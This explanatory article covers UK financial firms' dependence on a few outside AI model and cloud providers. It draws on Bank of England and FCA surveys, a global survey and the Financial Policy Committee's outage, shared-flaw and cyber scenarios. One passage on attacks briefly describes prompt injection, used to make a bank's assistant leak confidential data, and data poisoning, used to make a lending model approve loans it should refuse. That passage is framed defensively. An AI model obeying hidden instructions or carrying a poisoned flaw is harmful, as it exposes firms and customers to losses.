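# Financial firms' reliance on a few third-party AI model and cloud providers

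## What the 2024 survey of UK financial firms counted

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the United Kingdom buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from outside companies and often rent the computing it runs on. Many of these firms share some suppliers, which UK authorities regard as a possible source of systemic risk, the risk that a disruption damages the wider financial system and the services it provides to the economy. Much of the public evidence on how far firms share suppliers comes from surveys the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run since 2019.

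### The layers of supply

A firm that uses AI may depend on outside providers for cloud computing, models and data. In cloud computing, the firm rents processing power and storage in a provider's data centres instead of running its own machines. The models that run on this infrastructure are trained programs that turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. A firm can train its own model or pay a vendor for one. Firms also buy data from credit reference agencies and other aggregators, both to train models and to use as input once the models are in use.

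A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that users can adapt to many tasks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that developing one takes so much capital that financial firms generally rely on vendors. The vendors often deliver these models as a cloud service.

Firms build many smaller, specialised models themselves, but they can still depend on outside providers. For example, a bank's staff might write a model that detects fraudulent card payments, then train and run it on a cloud provider's machines with data from an outside aggregator. If the cloud provider had an outage, the bank could lose the use of its model.

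One company can also supply several layers. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes global technology companies that sell both AI models and the computing used to train and run them. A bank that rents computing from such a company and also uses its model relies on one supplier for both services.

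### The regulators and their survey

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, includes the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms, mainly to ensure that each is financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a separate body that regulates how a much larger number of firms treat customers and behave in markets. It also has a duty to promote competition. Banks and insurers answer to both regulators. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole, and it drew on the survey in its 2025 work on AI.

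The Bank of England published the results of the survey, the third in a series, on 21 November 2024 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The first two surveys, in 2019 and 2022, covered machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data. A fourth survey followed in 2026.

The 2024 survey received replies from 118 firms: 50 UK banks, 18 international banks with UK operations, 19 insurers and 31 others, including asset managers, brokers, consumer lenders, payment companies and exchanges. Well over half the replies came from banks, and the FPC later said it wanted more from underrepresented sectors in the next edition. Firms described their own AI, and the Bank and FCA published the answers only as anonymised totals.

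The earlier surveys drew on different groups of firms. In 2019 the Bank and FCA approached almost 300 firms and got 106 replies, as Connolly reported in *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning*. In 2022 they approached 168 firms and got 71 replies. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports that the Bank heard from 70% of the firms it approached, most of them banks and insurers, while the FCA heard from 21%. Larger firms dominated the sample, and no small fintech company or start-up replied. The two authorities warned against treating the findings as representative of the whole industry.

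### How much AI came from outside

Three quarters of the firms that replied in 2024 were using AI, compared with 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Among those that replied, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks were using AI. The median firm using AI had nine applications, which the 2024 survey called "use cases", while the median large UK bank had 39. Percentages of use cases therefore give large banks much more weight, because each application is counted separately.

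A third of all use cases were third-party implementations, meaning AI applications for which an outside company carries out most of the development or deployment. That was nearly double the 2022 share of 17%. The Bank of England and FCA took the increase as support for the view that exposure to outside suppliers would keep growing as models became more complex and outsourcing cheaper. In 2019 firms had built 76% of their applications internally, which implies an outside share of roughly 24%, so the share fell before it rose. Each survey covered a different set of firms, so some of that movement may be noise.

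Back-office areas had the highest shares of third-party implementations, which made up 65% of AI use cases in human resources, 64% in risk and compliance, and 56% in operations and IT. Operations and IT also had the most AI use cases, at about 22% of the total. These percentages suggest that it accounted for more than a third of all third-party implementations in the survey.

The definition depends on the word "most", which firms had to interpret themselves. A bank might pay for access to a vendor's language model and have its own engineers build a customer-service tool around it. The vendor did nearly all the work of making the model, but the bank did the work of putting it into service, so two banks with this arrangement could reasonably classify it differently. In 2022 the Bank of England and FCA had already described the line between internal and external as increasingly blurred because,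 as in the fraud example, an application that counts as internal may still use outside data and an outside cloud. The 33% figure does not include that kind of dependence.

Foundation models accounted for 17% of AI use cases in 2024. They were most common in legal work, where they made up 29% of applications. Gradient boosting, a much older technique that combines many small decision trees, was the most common type of model overall, at 32% of use cases.

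Firms also rated the materiality of each use case, which covers its scale (such as the number of customers affected or the value of exposures), its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. They rated 16% of use cases high, 22% medium and 62% low. The Bank of England and FCA reported the same split for third-party implementations alone, which implies that about 5% of all use cases were both third-party and highly material. Among foundation model use cases, 12% were rated high.

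That 5% is small, but each firm was judging how important a tool was to its own business. A tool that every bank rates as minor could still matter to the financial system if they all lost it at the same time, and the firms' individual ratings would not reflect that risk.

Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The Bank and FCA attributed this largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves.

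### What the top-three share measures

The survey's best-known figures are about concentration. The Bank and FCA asked each firm to list its top three outside providers for each of cloud, models and data. For each layer, they then pooled the answers and calculated the top-three share, which is the percentage of answers that named one of the three most common providers.

| Measure | Percentage of what | 2022 | 2024 |
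|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Firms that replied | 58% | 75% |
| Third-party implementations | Use cases | 17% | 33% |
| Top-three share, cloud | Mentions of cloud providers | Somewhat above 73% | 73% |
| Top-three share, models | Mentions of model providers | 18% | 44% |
| Top-three share, data | Mentions of data providers | 25% | 33% |

The survey must have counted mentions, with each naming of a provider by a firm counted once. The Bank of England and FCA describe three companies' 73% share as a share "of all named providers", which can sound like a share of distinct companies. But three companies make up 73% of a list only if the list has about four companies on it, and in 2022 firms had named ten cloud providers.

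The 73% is the share of all the cloud-provider names firms listed that belonged to the same three providers. Some press reports presented it as a share of cloud services. Tech Monitor described the top three as "providing 73% of cloud services", and Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* made the same claim. The survey has no figure for how much of financial firms' AI use depends on three companies, but reports like these make it easy to believe, as many people do, that the figure is 73%.

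In an invented example, ten firms each name exactly three cloud providers, and 22 of the 30 mentions (73%) go to the three most common providers. Each firm can contribute at most three of those 22 mentions, so seven firms could contribute only 21. At least eight of the ten firms (80%) must therefore use one or more of the three most common providers, and all ten may.

Now suppose the top three providers receive 13 of the 30 mentions, just under the 44% that the top three model providers received in the real survey. At least five firms must have named one of them, because four firms could supply only 12 mentions. All ten firms could still have done so, since 13 mentions are enough for each firm to name one. A 44% share is therefore consistent with half the firms using none of the top three, or with every firm using at least one.

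Even the lower limits depend on every firm naming three providers, and a firm with a single cloud supplier could name only one. If five firms in the example instead named the same three large providers, and the other five each named a different small provider, the top three would receive 15 of the 20 mentions, or 75%, although only half the firms used any of them.

The top-three share doesn't measure how much of the firms' AI use depends on those providers. Suppose each of the ten invented firms has ten AI applications and rents from the top three providers. If each firm runs one application in the cloud and the rest on its own machines, 10 of the 100 applications depend on those providers. If each firm runs all its applications in the cloud, all 100 do. The list of provider names is the same in both cases, so the top-three share is too.

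The real data for 2022 were close to the first case. The two leading cloud providers already looked dominant that year, but only 18% of firms' machine-learning applications ran in the cloud. Banks ran 8% of their applications there, and insurers ran 74%. The overall proportion has probably changed a good deal since, because so many new models are offered as cloud services, but the share held by the top three providers would not show by how much.

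In 2024 the Bank of England and FCA described the top three providers' cloud share as "somewhat lower" than two years earlier, but did not repeat the 2022 figure. The text of the 2022 report gives 75% for the top two providers and 43% for the leader alone. If the unit is the same, the top three must have had at least 75% in 2022, and the decline to 73% in 2024 may have been slight. But the Bank and FCA worded the 2022 percentages as shares of firms that use cloud services, while the 2024 figure is a share of named providers. The 75% is therefore only a rough minimum for the top three in 2022 and can't be used to measure a trend.

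The rise for models, from 18% to 44%, is too large to dismiss in the same way. In 2022 firms named 36 model providers, and the most popular served only 7% of firms. The spread of foundation models, which few companies can afford to develop, probably explains part of the rise. It may also reflect changes in the survey, which covered a different set of firms in 2024 and asked about AI in general rather than machine learning.

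### What the count leaves out

The top-three share counts every mention of a provider equally, regardless of how much the firm spends or how important the service is. A mention from a small building society counts as much as one from a bank with dozens of applications. A provider that hosts a bank's payment systems gets one mention, and so does a provider that hosts its staff-training videos.

Because firms could name only three providers, a firm that bought data from eight companies had to leave out five, presumably the less important ones. Small suppliers are the most likely to be left out, so the published shares may overstate how concentrated firms' full lists of suppliers are. The overstatement is probably greater for data than for cloud, where few firms need more than three providers.

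Because the Bank and FCA did not publish the names, outsiders cannot tell who the top three were. The obvious candidates for cloud are Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which Euronews (2021) named when it reported that the Bank of England and the Bank of France were worried about banks' reliance on a concentrated group of providers. The survey does not confirm this. It also does not show whether the top three cloud companies were among the top three for models, or whether the top three in 2024 were the same as in 2022. The rise from 18% to 44% need not mean that any particular company grew, since three newcomers could have displaced the old leaders.

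The survey can understate concentration because firms listed the companies they dealt with but not those companies' suppliers. This is its most important omission for systemic risk. If ten banks bought different fraud-detection models from ten vendors that all ran on the same cloud, their answers about models would show no concentration. None of these contracts would lead the banks to list the cloud provider, even though its failure would stop all ten models at once. The Financial Stability Board counts third-party dependencies among the AI vulnerabilities that authorities find hardest to monitor, partly because data are scarce and suppliers' arrangements are opaque. It also found that most AI surveys and reporting exercises by financial supervisors are voluntary for firms.

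The firms expected their dependence on third parties to deepen. Asked to rate AI-related risks to the financial system from 1 to 5, they put cybersecurity first, critical third-party dependencies second, and common data sets or models third. They expected cybersecurity to still rank first in three years, but the risk from critical third-party dependencies to grow the most. Among risks to firms and consumers, they expected some of the fastest growth in third-party dependencies and "hidden" models, which come embedded in other products. A firm that has not noticed the AI inside a product it bought cannot have listed its maker in the survey. These ratings are opinions, mostly from banks, though they come from the people who sign the contracts.

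## What the 2026 survey and a global survey add

The Bank of England and FCA published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. They received replies from 196 firms, up from 118 in 2024, but most of the figures come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. The results include a direct count of how many firms use the largest cloud providers and evidence on whether firms could replace those providers.

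### More AI systems, and more of the important ones from outside

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party implementations, as a share of all AI applications | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality applications, as a share of all AI applications | 16% | About 7% |
| Third-party implementations, as a share of high-materiality applications | 35% | 53% |
| Operations and IT, as a share of all AI applications | About 22% | About 31% |

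The two authorities cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons with earlier years, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). They presented the results as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector. The unit counted also changed, from the "use case" in 2024 to the "AI system" in 2026. A bank that uses one vendor's assistant in five departments might have reported five use cases in 2024 and one system in 2026, or the same number both times.

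A few large users also strongly influence the percentages. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, while almost half the firms reported ten systems or fewer (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). With weights like these, a rise of 14 percentage points in the third-party share at those ten firms would lift the overall figure by six points, the whole increase from 33% to 39%, even if the share at the other firms stayed the same.

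The increase among high-materiality systems, from 35% to 53%, is harder to explain as noise. These systems fell from 16% to about 7% of the total even though their number rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled. Some of that growth came from the larger sample, and much of the rest was probably in minor tools. Operations and IT grew from about 22% to about 31% of systems, and the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) that firms had deployed most widely were for office productivity and coding.

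Both the number of high-materiality systems and the third-party share of them grew, so the number of high-materiality third-party systems must have risen by roughly half or more. The fall to 7% therefore doesn't show that firms depended less on AI for important work.

In 2024, third-party and internal applications were about equally likely to have a high rating. The 2026 percentages imply that roughly 10% of third-party systems had a high rating, compared with about 5% of internal ones. The published percentages could reflect firms handing more of their important functions to vendors, or firms building so many small tools themselves that the average internal system became less important.

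The survey also gives a sense of how much outside dependence the third-party figure misses. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, accounted for 56% of systems, while third-party implementations accounted for 39%, so at least 17% of all systems were generative but counted as internal. Many of these probably consist of a firm's own software built around a vendor's model. Others may use models that the firm downloads and runs on its own machines, and those models would keep working if the developer shut down its service.

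### Nearly every firm uses one of three cloud providers

The top three cloud and compute providers held 79% of the 169 relationships that firms reported, where a relationship is one firm's use of one provider. The top-three share for cloud in 2024 was 73%, but that was a share of mentions, covered cloud alone, and came from a different group of firms. The six-point difference equals about ten of the 169 relationships.

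In the 2026 survey, 98% of respondents used at least one of the top three providers. The 2024 share was not a count of firms, so it left open whether the top three served nearly every firm or only about half of them.

If 98% of firms use at least one of three providers, the most widely used of the three must serve at least about a third of firms. Its share could be much higher, because firms can use more than one provider, and each of the three might serve most of the respondents.

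The 98% figure means that any serious failure at the largest provider would reach a large part of the sample, though the damage at each firm would depend on what that firm runs there. Like the top-three share, the figure does not measure how much of a firm's AI runs on these providers.

DIGIT's account of the concentration findings gives the top three providers' share only for cloud and compute. It includes no figures comparable to the 2024 shares of 44% for models and 33% for data, so readers can't tell from it whether the sharp rise in the model share between 2022 and 2024 continued.

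### A global survey that names the providers

The Bank and FCA did not name the top three providers in 2024. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, does name providers, but it covers a very different group of firms. It draws on 628 organisations that answered between October 2025 and January 2026: 352 financial firms, 146 companies selling AI to the industry, and 130 central banks and other regulators.

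Among the 342 financial firms that answered the question on foundation models, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These are shares of firms, and they add up to 168% because a firm can use more than one provider. The top-three share in the Bank and FCA's surveys is a share of mentions or relationships, each of which belongs to one provider, so it can't exceed 100%.

The Cambridge counts show both the share of firms using a provider and its share of all mentions. Financial firms named the twelve model providers for which the report has figures 943 times in all. OpenAI received 261 of those mentions, or 28%, although 76% of the firms used it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 573, or about 61%. That percentage would be lower if firms also named providers outside the twelve.

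This 61% is not directly comparable with the 44% for models in the 2024 UK survey, so the difference does not show that concentration increased. The UK question covered models of every kind, including credit-scoring and fraud models from specialist vendors, and each firm could list only three providers. The Cambridge question was about foundation models and had no similar limit, and firms named close to three providers each on average.

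The two measures are easy to mix up, even within one report. In a contribution to the Cambridge study, Vatsala Shreeti, Kumar Rishabh and Jon Frost of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, write that five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models respondents use. By the study's own counts for all respondents, the five most popular providers received about 77% of the mentions of named providers, or about 68% when the "others" category is included. Shreeti, Rishabh and Frost may have meant a share of users.

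For cloud computing, 46% of the financial firms used Amazon Web Services, 29% used Microsoft Azure and 24% used Google Cloud. The researchers also state that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the industry. The three percentages alone don't give this combined share, because some firms may use more than one provider. It could be as low as 46%, if every Azure and Google customer also used Amazon, or as high as 86%, since 14% of firms used no cloud provider. A share above 80% means most firms using a top-three cloud used only one of them, and very few cloud users used none of the three.

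This figure broadly agrees with the UK's 98%, and the sample is an obvious reason it is lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recruited volunteers through partner organisations, professional networks and LinkedIn. More than half of the financial firms were fintechs, 58% were based in emerging or developing economies, and 37% had about 50 employees or fewer. The researchers warn that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply.

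UK banks and insurers have more in common with the 144 traditional institutions in the sample, which were less likely to use each model provider. Of these institutions, 64% used OpenAI's models, 47% used Google's and 24% used Anthropic's. The order of the cloud companies was also different in this group, with Azure at 43% and Amazon at 29%. The leading provider thus depends on which firms are in the sample, and these figures do not establish who leads in the UK. The researchers expected the model rankings to have shifted in the months after the survey closed.

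The layers of supply overlap, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell both foundation models and cloud computing. Google was near the top of both lists. Few of the regulators in the Cambridge survey collected data on the AI suppliers of the firms they oversee, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

### Whether firms could leave

Heavy use of one provider is less dangerous if customers can move quickly to another. The UK survey therefore covered both how critical each cloud and compute relationship was and how hard the provider would be to replace. A firm may be able to manage either problem alone, by waiting for an unimportant service to return or by switching from a critical one that is easy to replace. Firms described 37% of the 169 relationships, or about 63, as both highly critical and hard to replace.

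In 35% of those relationships, or about 22, the firm had a tested exit plan for moving the service to another provider or in-house. In the other 41 or so, roughly a quarter of the total, the firm relied heavily on a provider it could not easily replace and had no tested exit plan. One firm may account for several of these relationships. The numbers are also small enough that six or seven more tested plans would have raised the 35% to about 45%.

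Some of these relationships were with smaller providers. But firms had only about 36 relationships outside the top three, so at least about 27 of the 63 must have been with the three largest.

A tested plan is also weaker protection than it may sound. The test may be only a discussion, or it may involve moving live work to another provider and checking that it runs. Even a thorough plan usually assumes the bank will have time to copy data and rebuild software before it leaves. Such a plan could help if the provider raised its prices or announced that it was closing a service, but it would help much less if the provider suddenly stopped working.

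According to Wraight, the technology trade body techUK argued in November 2026 that UK finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, provided that it has capability, control and choice. Firms can choose between cloud companies when they first sign a contract, but the 41 relationships without a tested exit suggest that they often have much less choice afterwards.

The 169 relationships concern computing. There is less evidence on how easily firms can replace a model, and the best available comes from outside finance. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it.

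Only 13% of respondents whose company had switched models said it took almost no effort, even though many companies route their requests through software that lets an engineer change models by editing one line of code. Switching took at least a few weeks of extra engineering for 70%, and more than a month for 36%. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework the application because the new model performed worse or went back to the old model.

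Models are difficult to replace because engineers fit other parts of the system to them, such as the instructions, the tools the model can call and the tests it has to pass. Some companies also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and that work does not carry over to a replacement. The payments company PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning partly for this reason. Its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, said that with each new model "you have to now fine-tune again".

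This is weaker evidence than the UK survey because the respondents came from many industries and their companies had chosen when to switch. Companies that expected trouble may not have tried, so the figures may make switching look easier than it is. Companies that were disappointed could also return to the old model, which a bank could not do if its provider had withdrawn the model or gone out of business.

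### Relying on the vendor's word

A firm needs to know how a system works to replace it or to notice that it has gone wrong. Only 24% of respondents to the UK survey reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Vendor assurance is evidence a supplier provides about its own product, such as an audit report or a security certificate. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes or pay compensation, but a bank's staff can't learn from it why a model has begun to reject good loan applications.

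The most common governance difficulty, which 54% of respondents chose, was applying model risk management to vendors' models. Banks normally validate a model before use, document its limits and check its performance afterwards, which is hard to do when its training data and inner workings belong to someone else. Although 94% of respondents to the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar proportion reported periodic reviews.

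Forty percent of respondents cited information security and operational resilience, the ability to keep vital services running through a disruption, as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, and 34% cited limited transparency. Dependence on suppliers that firms cannot do without was already a high or severe concern for 40%, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

Vendors can also change a system after a firm has approved it. If updates install automatically, a bank that validated a model in March may be running a different one in June. About a quarter of the 48 firms that answered the survey's question on this reported automatic updates from vendors. That is only about 12 firms, and three more would have raised the share to 31%. The result shows that the practice exists among UK financial firms, but the group is too small to establish how common it is.

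## How dependence on common providers could harm the financial system

Sharing a supplier does no harm in itself, but the FPC explained how it could lead to harm in an edition of *Financial Stability in Focus* on AI, which the Bank of England published on 9 April 2025. The committee had four areas of concern. Banks and insurers may use AI for more of their core decisions, such as who gets a loan and what an insurance policy costs. Traders and fund managers may use it to choose investments. AI providers may suffer disruptions. Attackers may use AI against financial firms or exploit weaknesses in the AI those firms have installed.

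Only the concern about suppliers is directly about dependence on a few companies, but shared models matter in the other areas too. They could lead many banks to misjudge the same loans or many funds to buy the same assets, and could give an attacker the same way into many firms.

### Why careful firms can still make a fragile system

The FPC distinguishes weaknesses within a single firm from weaknesses of the financial system. If a bank never tests its lending model, the weakness is within that firm, and its supervisor can tell it to start testing. A systemic weakness, such as many banks depending on one model, makes a shock do more damage across firms. No single bank can remove a systemic weakness, and one can arise even if every bank has behaved sensibly.

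In a hypothetical example, ten banks each run payments on their own machines, which fail for ten hours a year at different times. A cloud provider offers a service that fails for only five hours a year. Each bank would halve its downtime by moving, and its supervisor would have good reason to approve. But once all ten have moved, they fail at the same time. A customer with accounts at two of the banks can no longer pay from one when the other is down.

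The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) argues that firms may lack the information or incentive to consider the system as a whole. A bank doesn't normally know which providers its competitors depend on. Even if it did, choosing a less reliable provider to spread the risk would disadvantage the bank and its own customers, while much of the benefit would go to everyone else. The FPC applied similar reasoning to AI agents in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (Bank of England, 2026). A firm deciding whether to use them might not consider the harm to others from more payments fraud or sharper market movements.

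### An outage that stops many firms at once

In the FPC's outage scenario, firms rely heavily on vendors' models to serve customers. One or more widely used models then fail, and many firms cannot deliver vital services such as time-critical payments. The committee noted that a flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike had already interrupted banking and payment services in July 2024.

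Suppose several banks use the same vendor's model to check outgoing payments for fraud, and release each payment only after the model has scored it. If the model stops working, payments queue at all of them. Few customers would notice a ten-minute delay, but a delay past the end of the day could hold up a house purchase or leave a company's staff unpaid, and people waiting for the money might then miss payments of their own.

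An outage would do this much damage only if the model was part of a vital service, many firms used it for that purpose, the outage lasted longer than the work could be delayed, and the firms had no other way to do it. Losing a tool that summarises meetings, for example, would not stop any payments.

The FPC was particularly concerned about cases where firms could not move quickly to another provider. Switching models took most companies in the VentureBeat survey at least a few weeks, so a bank that has not prepared a replacement has little chance of switching during an outage that lasts hours. Even prepared banks might compete for the same spare capacity if they all turned to one alternative provider.

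A firm can break this chain with a fallback that does not depend on the failed provider. In the fraud example, a bank could keep a simple set of rules on its own machines. The rules would miss more fraud and block more honest payments than the model, but most payments would go through. The bank would have to pay to maintain and test the fallback even if it never used it.

UK regulators already require firms to set impact tolerances, which are limits on how much disruption to an important service they are prepared to accept. But individual firms' fallbacks may not work together, because a payment needs working systems at both the sender's bank and the recipient's. In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November, the committee supported work with the industry to identify the minimum activities that payments and financial markets must keep going or restore after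 a severe disruption. The work also examines whether firms' existing workarounds could together sustain those activities.

### A flaw that leads many firms to the same mistake

Shared models can also cause harm without an outage. In an example from the FPC, many firms rely on the same open-source model components or data libraries, which contain a significant error or bias that nobody has noticed. Lenders that use them underestimate the risk of certain loans, so they lend too much and charge too little. When the borrowers default, several large banks lose money at the same time. They may then cut lending to other customers, or the losses may damage confidence in the wider financial system.

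The committee compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, when the collective mispricing of risk contributed to a debt bubble. If most lenders instead overestimated the risk of lending to the same group, the harm to customers would be more direct, because people in that group could find it hard to borrow anywhere. Lenders might later face legal challenges and have to pay compensation, and there might be disputes over who was liable for a model's decision.

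A flaw in an AI model that many banks use to price loans is harder to notice than an outage. When an outage stops payments, customers report it within minutes, but loans that a flawed model misprices may take years to default. Until then, a bank won't find the error by comparing its prices with those of competitors that use the same model, because their prices will be wrong in the same way.

A shared model could lead many investors to hold similar positions. If prices then fell, investors who had borrowed to buy the assets might have to sell at the same time, pushing prices down further. Economists call this a fire sale. A shared model is not enough to cause one, because investors with little debt can wait for prices to recover, and other investors may buy if their own models give higher valuations.

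The FPC's conversations with trading firms suggest that common vendors are not yet a strong source of this risk. High-speed trading firms and hedge funds that use quantitative strategies tend to build their own models, and no technique has generally outperformed the rest. The firms could still converge on similar designs or train their models on the same data, which might make their trades alike even without a common supplier.

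The lending scenario would cause serious damage only if the flaw got past each bank's own checks and affected a large volume of loans. Banks can prevent this by testing the model against their own loan records, or by limiting their lending to any one group of borrowers whatever the model recommends. If those controls failed, the banks' capital, which is shareholder funding that absorbs losses, would reduce the damage.

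In March 2026 the FPC found little evidence that firms used advanced AI, such as generative AI and complex neural networks, for core lending, insurance or trading decisions. Firms had judged that the potential gains did not justify the risks, because the systems were too hard to interpret and predict. According to the Bank of England, some lenders already used older methods such as gradient boosting to score applications and set prices, and insurers widely used AI-based models for pricing. A shared flaw in those older models could cause the same harm.

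### Whether more providers would make errors less alike

If the danger comes from firms depending on one model, they could reduce it by using different ones. How much this helps depends on whether those models make different mistakes.

Suppose ten banks use the same lending model, and it has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. There is then a 5% chance that all ten misjudge their loans. If five of the banks switch to a second model with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten misjudge their loans falls to 0.25%.

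Suppose instead that the two models have something in common, such as training data, so that when one is flawed there is a 40% chance that the other is too. The chance that all ten banks are wrong is then 2%, which is lower than with a single provider but eight times the figure for independent models. The three cases differ in how often the banks are wrong together, but the average number of banks with a flawed model is half a bank in each, because every bank always has a 5% chance of being wrong.

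In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what they called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their mathematical model, two employers choose from the same applicants, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own independent human evaluator. Under some conditions each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, because it is more accurate than the humans. Yet when both use it, their combined hires can be worse than if both had used human evaluators, because one independent evaluator may spot a good applicant whom the other missed.

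The result supports the FPC's point that sensible individual choices can lead to a worse collective outcome, and it holds even without a crisis or a faulty algorithm. But the employers in the model compete for a limited number of applicants, whereas several banks can lend to the same customer, and the model leaves out losses that spread from one firm to another. It therefore gives little indication of how large the effect would be in banking.

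Experiments suggest that language models from different suppliers can make similar errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of the remaining ones in common.

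Those experiments used test questions and a job application screening task, so they don't measure how often lending models share errors. A lender's gradient boosting model also works differently from a language model. But lenders that buy data from the same credit reference agency may all train their models on the same inaccurate records, which could lead the models to make the same errors.

Financial firms that use the same AI technology could be exposed to shared risks even when they use it for different purposes, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a bank considering a loan to a property company and a fund buying that company's bonds might both rely on the same mistaken assessment of the property market.

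In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, treated firms' use of similar models as a separate concern from their reliance on a few suppliers. A bank that adds a second provider with separate infrastructure can keep a service running when the first is down, even if both providers' models make the same mistakes. To guard against those mistakes, the bank needs a second model that errs in different cases, which it can confirm only by testing both models on the same examples.

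### A weakness that lets one attack reach many firms

An attacker can break into a common supplier and use its connections to reach its customers. An attacker can also find a weakness in a model or piece of software that many firms have installed, then use the same method against each of them, even if the supplier's own systems are secure and the firms run the software on separate machines.

AI adds its own weaknesses. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, for example to make a bank's customer-service assistant reveal confidential information. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model, which could lead a lending model to approve loans it should refuse. An attacker could therefore deliberately create the kind of shared flaw that the FPC feared might arise by accident.

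Such an attack could threaten the financial system only if many important firms had the same weakness, the attacker could exploit it before they fixed it, and the attack reached something vital. Firms can limit the damage by restricting what a model may see and do, so that an attacker who controls a customer-service assistant cannot move money. They can also fix known flaws quickly and keep copies of critical data where the attacker can't alter them.

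These defences became more urgent in 2026, as the most advanced AI models got much better at finding flaws in software. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Each fix removes a weakness attackers could have used. But a firm that installs many more fixes, with less time to test each one, is more likely to install a faulty one that causes an outage.

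The FPC set out three scenarios in July. In the most favourable, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but firms may come to rely on a handful of AI developers for cyber defence, which would be a new form of concentration. In the worst, attackers gain powerful tools faster than firms can adapt, and unrepaired flaws build up across the sector. Suppliers might then be unable to help all affected customers at once.

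In the middle scenario, large firms strengthen their own defences, but disruption reaches them through suppliers, common software and other industries such as telecoms. For example, a supplier that discovers an intruder, or a flaw it cannot repair quickly, may switch off its service as a precaution to protect its customers. Every bank that uses the service then loses it, even if the attacker has not reached any bank. The shutdown may be the right decision for the supplier and prevent a much worse breach, but banks without a fallback face the same problem as in any other outage.

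The July scenarios depend on how quickly attackers' tools improve and spread. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the latest models could complete multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests did not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. The FPC warned firms not to assume that this limit would last.

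### Forces for and against concentration

The FPC thought the cost and complexity of advanced models could increase concentration, as could vertical integration, where one company owns several layers of supply. It also saw factors that could reduce concentration, including the wide availability of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

Downloading an open-source model can help protect a bank from an outage at the developer, but banks that use the same model still share its errors and security flaws. The FPC's example of a shared flaw involved open-source components. A market with many suppliers could therefore still be fragile if most of them built their products on the same few models.

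AI could also make the system safer. Better use of data could help investors understand their risks, so that fewer of them have to sell when prices fall. It could also let fund managers tailor strategies to individual clients, which might make investments less alike. The FPC treats both the benefits and the risks as possibilities, and does not try to calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

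### From scenarios to monitoring

The April 2025 analysis describes possible scenarios but gives no probabilities for them and no estimates of the losses they would cause. A bank can therefore use it to help decide what to test, but not how much to spend on a second provider.

The FPC planned to monitor risks from AI suppliers using survey data on third-party implementations, the market shares of common providers and information that supervisors gather from firms. Market shares don't show which services would stop if a provider failed, but supervisors can ask banks directly. The committee also acknowledged that AI is hard to monitor because firms use it in many internal processes, so its effects may not show up in market data or measures of firms' resilience. New reporting requirements that take effect on 18 March 2027 should show the authorities more clearly which important suppliers firms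 share.

In March 2026 the committee concluded that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. By July it saw a significant increase in risk from cyber and operational weaknesses. The two judgements are compatible, because an attacker can use AI against a bank that has not adopted it. The summary of the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that advances in AI were deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, also warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

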